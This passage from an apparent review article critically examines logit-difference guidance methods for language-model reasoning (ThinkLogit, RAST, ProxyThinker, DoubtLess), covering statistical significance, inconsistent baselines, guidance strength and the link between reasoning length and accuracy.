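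By this measure, ThinkLogit's main result rests on three of the six tests. The guided target's lead over the better single model is 3.6 standard errors on MATH level 5, 3.3 on LiveCodeBench and 2.8 on GPQA Diamond. It is below 2 on both AIMEs and on the AMC. In RAST, the guided target leads the 7B guider by 0.8 points on the AIME, which is about eight answers in 960, or half a standard error.

*DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) gives confidence intervals for a related method that shortens a model's reasoning. On AIME 2025, with three answers per problem, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −11.1 to +10.0 points. Over all 528 problems in the paper's seven tests, the interval is narrower, from −2.8 to +1.0 points.

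They also ran a control that kept the sizes of the logit adjustments at each generation step but assigned them to tokens at random. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 3.3 points, which is more than several of the gains reported for guidance on that exam.

Gains are less likely to hold when settings are chosen on a small test. Luo and Chen tuned a rival method on AIME 2026, where its best setting gained 10.0 points. The same setting gained 1.1 points on each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and 0.2 over the seven tests together.

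### One model, several baselines

Untrained Qwen2.5-32B scores 3.3% on AIME 2024 in RAST and 14.6% in ThinkLogit. Both papers then report how far guidance lifts it.

If RAST's baseline had been 14.6%, the recovery rate with the 14B pair would be 28% instead of 62%, and the 12.5% it reached with the 1.5B pair would be a loss. This comparison is unfair because RAST's guided model sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and might also have scored higher at 0.6. Still, the gap between the two baselines is nearly as large as the gain Ouyang and colleagues report with their 7B pair.

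This is a common problem in research on reasoning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that mathematics scores are highly sensitive to decoding settings, random seeds, prompt wording, hardware and software. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting-model scores in recent reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results, looking for baselines that were too low. They point out that when a baseline is too low, training may be teaching the model to cope with the test's format rather than to reason better. The same objection applies to guidance whenever the target is a base model.

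Scores for the same model can differ slightly even within one paper. Feng and colleagues list R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 56.7% and 40.5% on the two AIMEs in one table and at 56.3% and 39.5% in another. Their evaluations use 960 answers per exam, so a score can shift by a point with no change to the model.

Even with greedy decoding, a model's answers can change with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is largest for reasoning models, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the answer. This variation affects ProxyThinker's main results and ThinkLogit's tests on other model families, which both use greedy decoding.

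The measured gain can also depend on how the unguided target is run, because guidance adds two models and often changes how the work is divided among the GPUs. A good control would be to run the target in the guidance software with α = 0, keeping the prompt, temperature and number of samples the same. Any difference between that run and one at α = 1 would then come from the logit difference.

### Where both models contribute

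The next table shows how many percentage points the guided target scores above each of its two component models. The smaller number in each row is the gain over the better of the two.

| Experiment | Lead over target | Lead over guider |
|---|---|---|
| RAST, 7B pair, AIME 2024 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| RAST, 7B pair, MATH-500 | 10.4 | 2.7 |
| RAST, 7B pair, Minerva | 11.0 | 6.1 |
| ThinkLogit, AIME 2025 | 10.9 | 0.4 |
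| ThinkLogit, MATH level 5 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| ThinkLogit, GPQA Diamond | 4.9 | 12.9 |
| ThinkLogit, LiveCodeBench | 5.8 | 17.9 |
| ProxyThinker, 32B with VL-Rethinker-7B, MathVista | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The gain over the target alone is largest in contest mathematics, which most of the guiders trained on, but the guider alone already achieves most of that gain. The target has more to contribute in undergraduate science, graduate science and programming, where the guided model scores about five or six points higher than either the target or the guider alone. The byte-level experiments by Hayase and colleagues fit this pattern, with large leads over both models on tests of arithmetic and general knowledge. MMMU does not fit it, since guidance slightly lowered the 32B target's score on those college-level questions. The target's knowledge is not enough if the guider learned nothing useful for the task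 in training.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, RAST, is weak on the AIME. They suggest that small models may not capture the abstract, many-step reasoning the exam requires. That is plausible, but RAST's trained 7B and 14B models have AIME scores too similar (15.6% and 14.4%) to test the idea.

#### The guider and the model subtracted from it

A strong guider helps, but the logit difference depends on how the guider differs from the small base. *LightReasoner* (2025), which fine-tunes a model on its differences from a weaker one, provides some evidence of this from training. Contrasting Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B gave an average gain of 12.1%, although the two are the same size. The gains shrank as the weaker model approached the stronger one's ability, and when the subtracted model was the better of the two, training did almost nothing or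 did harm.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on many pairs of guider and subtracted models. When they kept Qwen3-4B as the subtracted model and used stronger guiders, Qwen3-8B kept improving, but its gain as a share of the guider's advantage over Qwen3-4B fell from about 100% to 87%.

These results do not give a rule for choosing a guider by its test scores. On MathVision, OpenVLThinker-7B was almost no better than its small base model, yet it helped the 32B target and hurt the 72B one.

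#### Size gap and guidance strength

In RAST, the same pair generally recovers less of the gap as the target grows. The effect of size is hard to separate from that of ability, though, because small pairs are usually also weak. Guiding the same target with two guiders of different sizes but equal scores would separate the two effects.

The best α varies too much between studies to carry over from one to another. ThinkLogit performs best at α = 1. RAST performs best at 0.5 on MATH-500, but its main experiments use 1, so their results may slightly understate the method's performance. DoubtLess uses 5, but it scales the difference between one model's logits under two instructions, which is probably much smaller at each token than the differences in the other two studies.

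Luo and Chen show that changing the small model without adjusting α can reduce accuracy. At α = 5, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 72.2% with guidance from a 0.6B model. At the same α, it fell to 50.0% with a 1.7B model and 52.2% with a 4B model. The larger guiders produced a stronger contrast, and Luo and Chen had not lowered α to match. Anyone who upgrades a guider should therefore repeat the search for α, using problems that are not in the final test.

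### Changing length without changing accuracy

ThinkLogit makes answers about five times as long and more accurate, but the added length may not be the reason for the improvement. DoubtLess uses the same kind of arithmetic in the opposite direction, which helps to separate length from accuracy.

It needs no trained guider. A small reasoning model processes the large model's text twice at every token. One copy has an instruction to go straight to the answer without rechecking, and the other has an instruction to check every step and consider alternatives. The large model's logits become

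guided logits = target logits + α × (brief logits − verbose logits)

The adjustment applies to the reasoning but not to the final answer. It is limited to tokens that were already likely under the large model, and it leaves the logit for ending the reasoning unchanged.

With Qwen3-0.6B steering Qwen3-32B, this removed 31% of the reasoning tokens across seven tests. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Luo and Chen call this unchanged, though the interval given above also includes a loss of nearly three points. The placebo with random tokens changed the length by only 1%, so the shortening depends on which tokens the small model discourages.

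DoubtLess mostly removed the checking that the model did after finding the answer. Among problems answered correctly both with and without DoubtLess, between 65% and 89% of the removed tokens came after the correct answer first appeared, depending on the test. On one AIME problem, the unguided model reached the answer after about 1,000 tokens, then used another 2,369 to confirm it, compared with 523 with DoubtLess.

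Reversing the sign of α made the reasoning 26% longer on AIME 2025. Accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.3%, or one more correct answer out of 90. The token limit may have hidden part of the benefit, since the share of answers that reached it rose from 13% to 21%.

Shortening the output does lower scores once the cuts remove useful reasoning. Doubling α to 10 removed 36% of the tokens and lowered the score by 7.8 points. The 1.7B and 4B models removed almost 60% and lowered it by 20 points or more.

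A 0.6B model can do this job because, as Luo and Chen argue, it only has to judge whether the next sentence starts another check, not solve the problem. That judgment depends largely on the sentence's form. A guider that makes a target model write longer answers could also be relying largely on form, which is one reason not to take ThinkLogit's longer answers as a sign of better reasoning. In ThinkLogit, half-strength guidance made AMC answers almost three times as long and much less accurate.

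DoubtLess gives another reason to be wary of counting reasoning words. On AIME 2025, the model wrote "wait" 3.2 times per thousand tokens without DoubtLess and 3.6 times with it, although it rechecked far less with DoubtLess. This rate corrects for length, but it does not measure how much checking a model does or whether the checks are useful.

Accuracy can rise because a model finishes in time. Luo and Chen gave a programming agent 4,096 tokens to think before each attempt. Without guidance, it used them all in 16% to 20% of its turns and wrote no program. DoubtLess halved the number of such turns and raised the pass rate by 2.0 points. A cruder method, which among other things stops the thinking when 80% of the tokens are used, raised it by 4.5 points. Both methods could have achieved these gains without improving the agent's reasoning.

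### From Qwen2.5 to current models

ThinkLogit and RAST rely mainly on Qwen2.5 targets, which are base models from 2024 with no training for long reasoning. Newer families such as Qwen3, EXAONE-4.0 and Granite-4.2 include large models that already reason at length. Someone using one of these models does not need a 1.5B guider to get long reasoning.

A guider could still offer the gains that further training brings to a model that already reasons. The direct evidence is thin, since ThinkLogit's gains on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could be chance. Feng and colleagues have better evidence, though it comes from training with their logit difference, which improved Qwen3-4B, a model that already reasoned at length. They also trained Qwen3-1.7B with one pair and then a second, and report that the gains accumulated. Guidance might have produced similar gains, but they did not test it.

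Qwen2.5 may also be an unusually easy model to improve. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied Qwen3-8B) discuss reports that reinforcement learning works even with random or incorrect rewards. These results come mostly from Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, the AMC and the AIME, the same models and tests that dominate the research on guidance. If almost any guidance that is roughly right improves Qwen2.5 on these tests, a gain there is weak evidence that the guidance is good. A placebo like Luo and Chen's could have tested this for ThinkLogit and RAST.

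RAST's and ThinkLogit's results on other families suggest that the effect is not confined to Qwen, though the size of the gain varies widely.

Separate teams have found similar effects, which is somewhat reassuring. Ouyang, Xiao and Yu Meng worked on both RAST and ProxyThinker, so those two studies are not fully independent, but ThinkLogit comes from another group. Yang, Li and colleagues came closest to a replication on a newer model family when they guided Qwen3-4B-Base, but that target is also a base model and is only about twice the size of its guider.

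DoubtLess is the broadest test of small-model steering on reasoning models. Using a small model from the same family as each large one, it cut reasoning tokens by 25% for EXAONE-4.0-32B and 40% for Granite-4.2-30B on two contests, without lowering accuracy. It also cut reasoning by 29% to 52% in a version of Qwen3-32B already trained to be brief. These results show that a small model's logits can still influence large reasoning models, but so far they have done more to cut unnecessary reasoning than to help these models solve problems they would otherwise get wrong.
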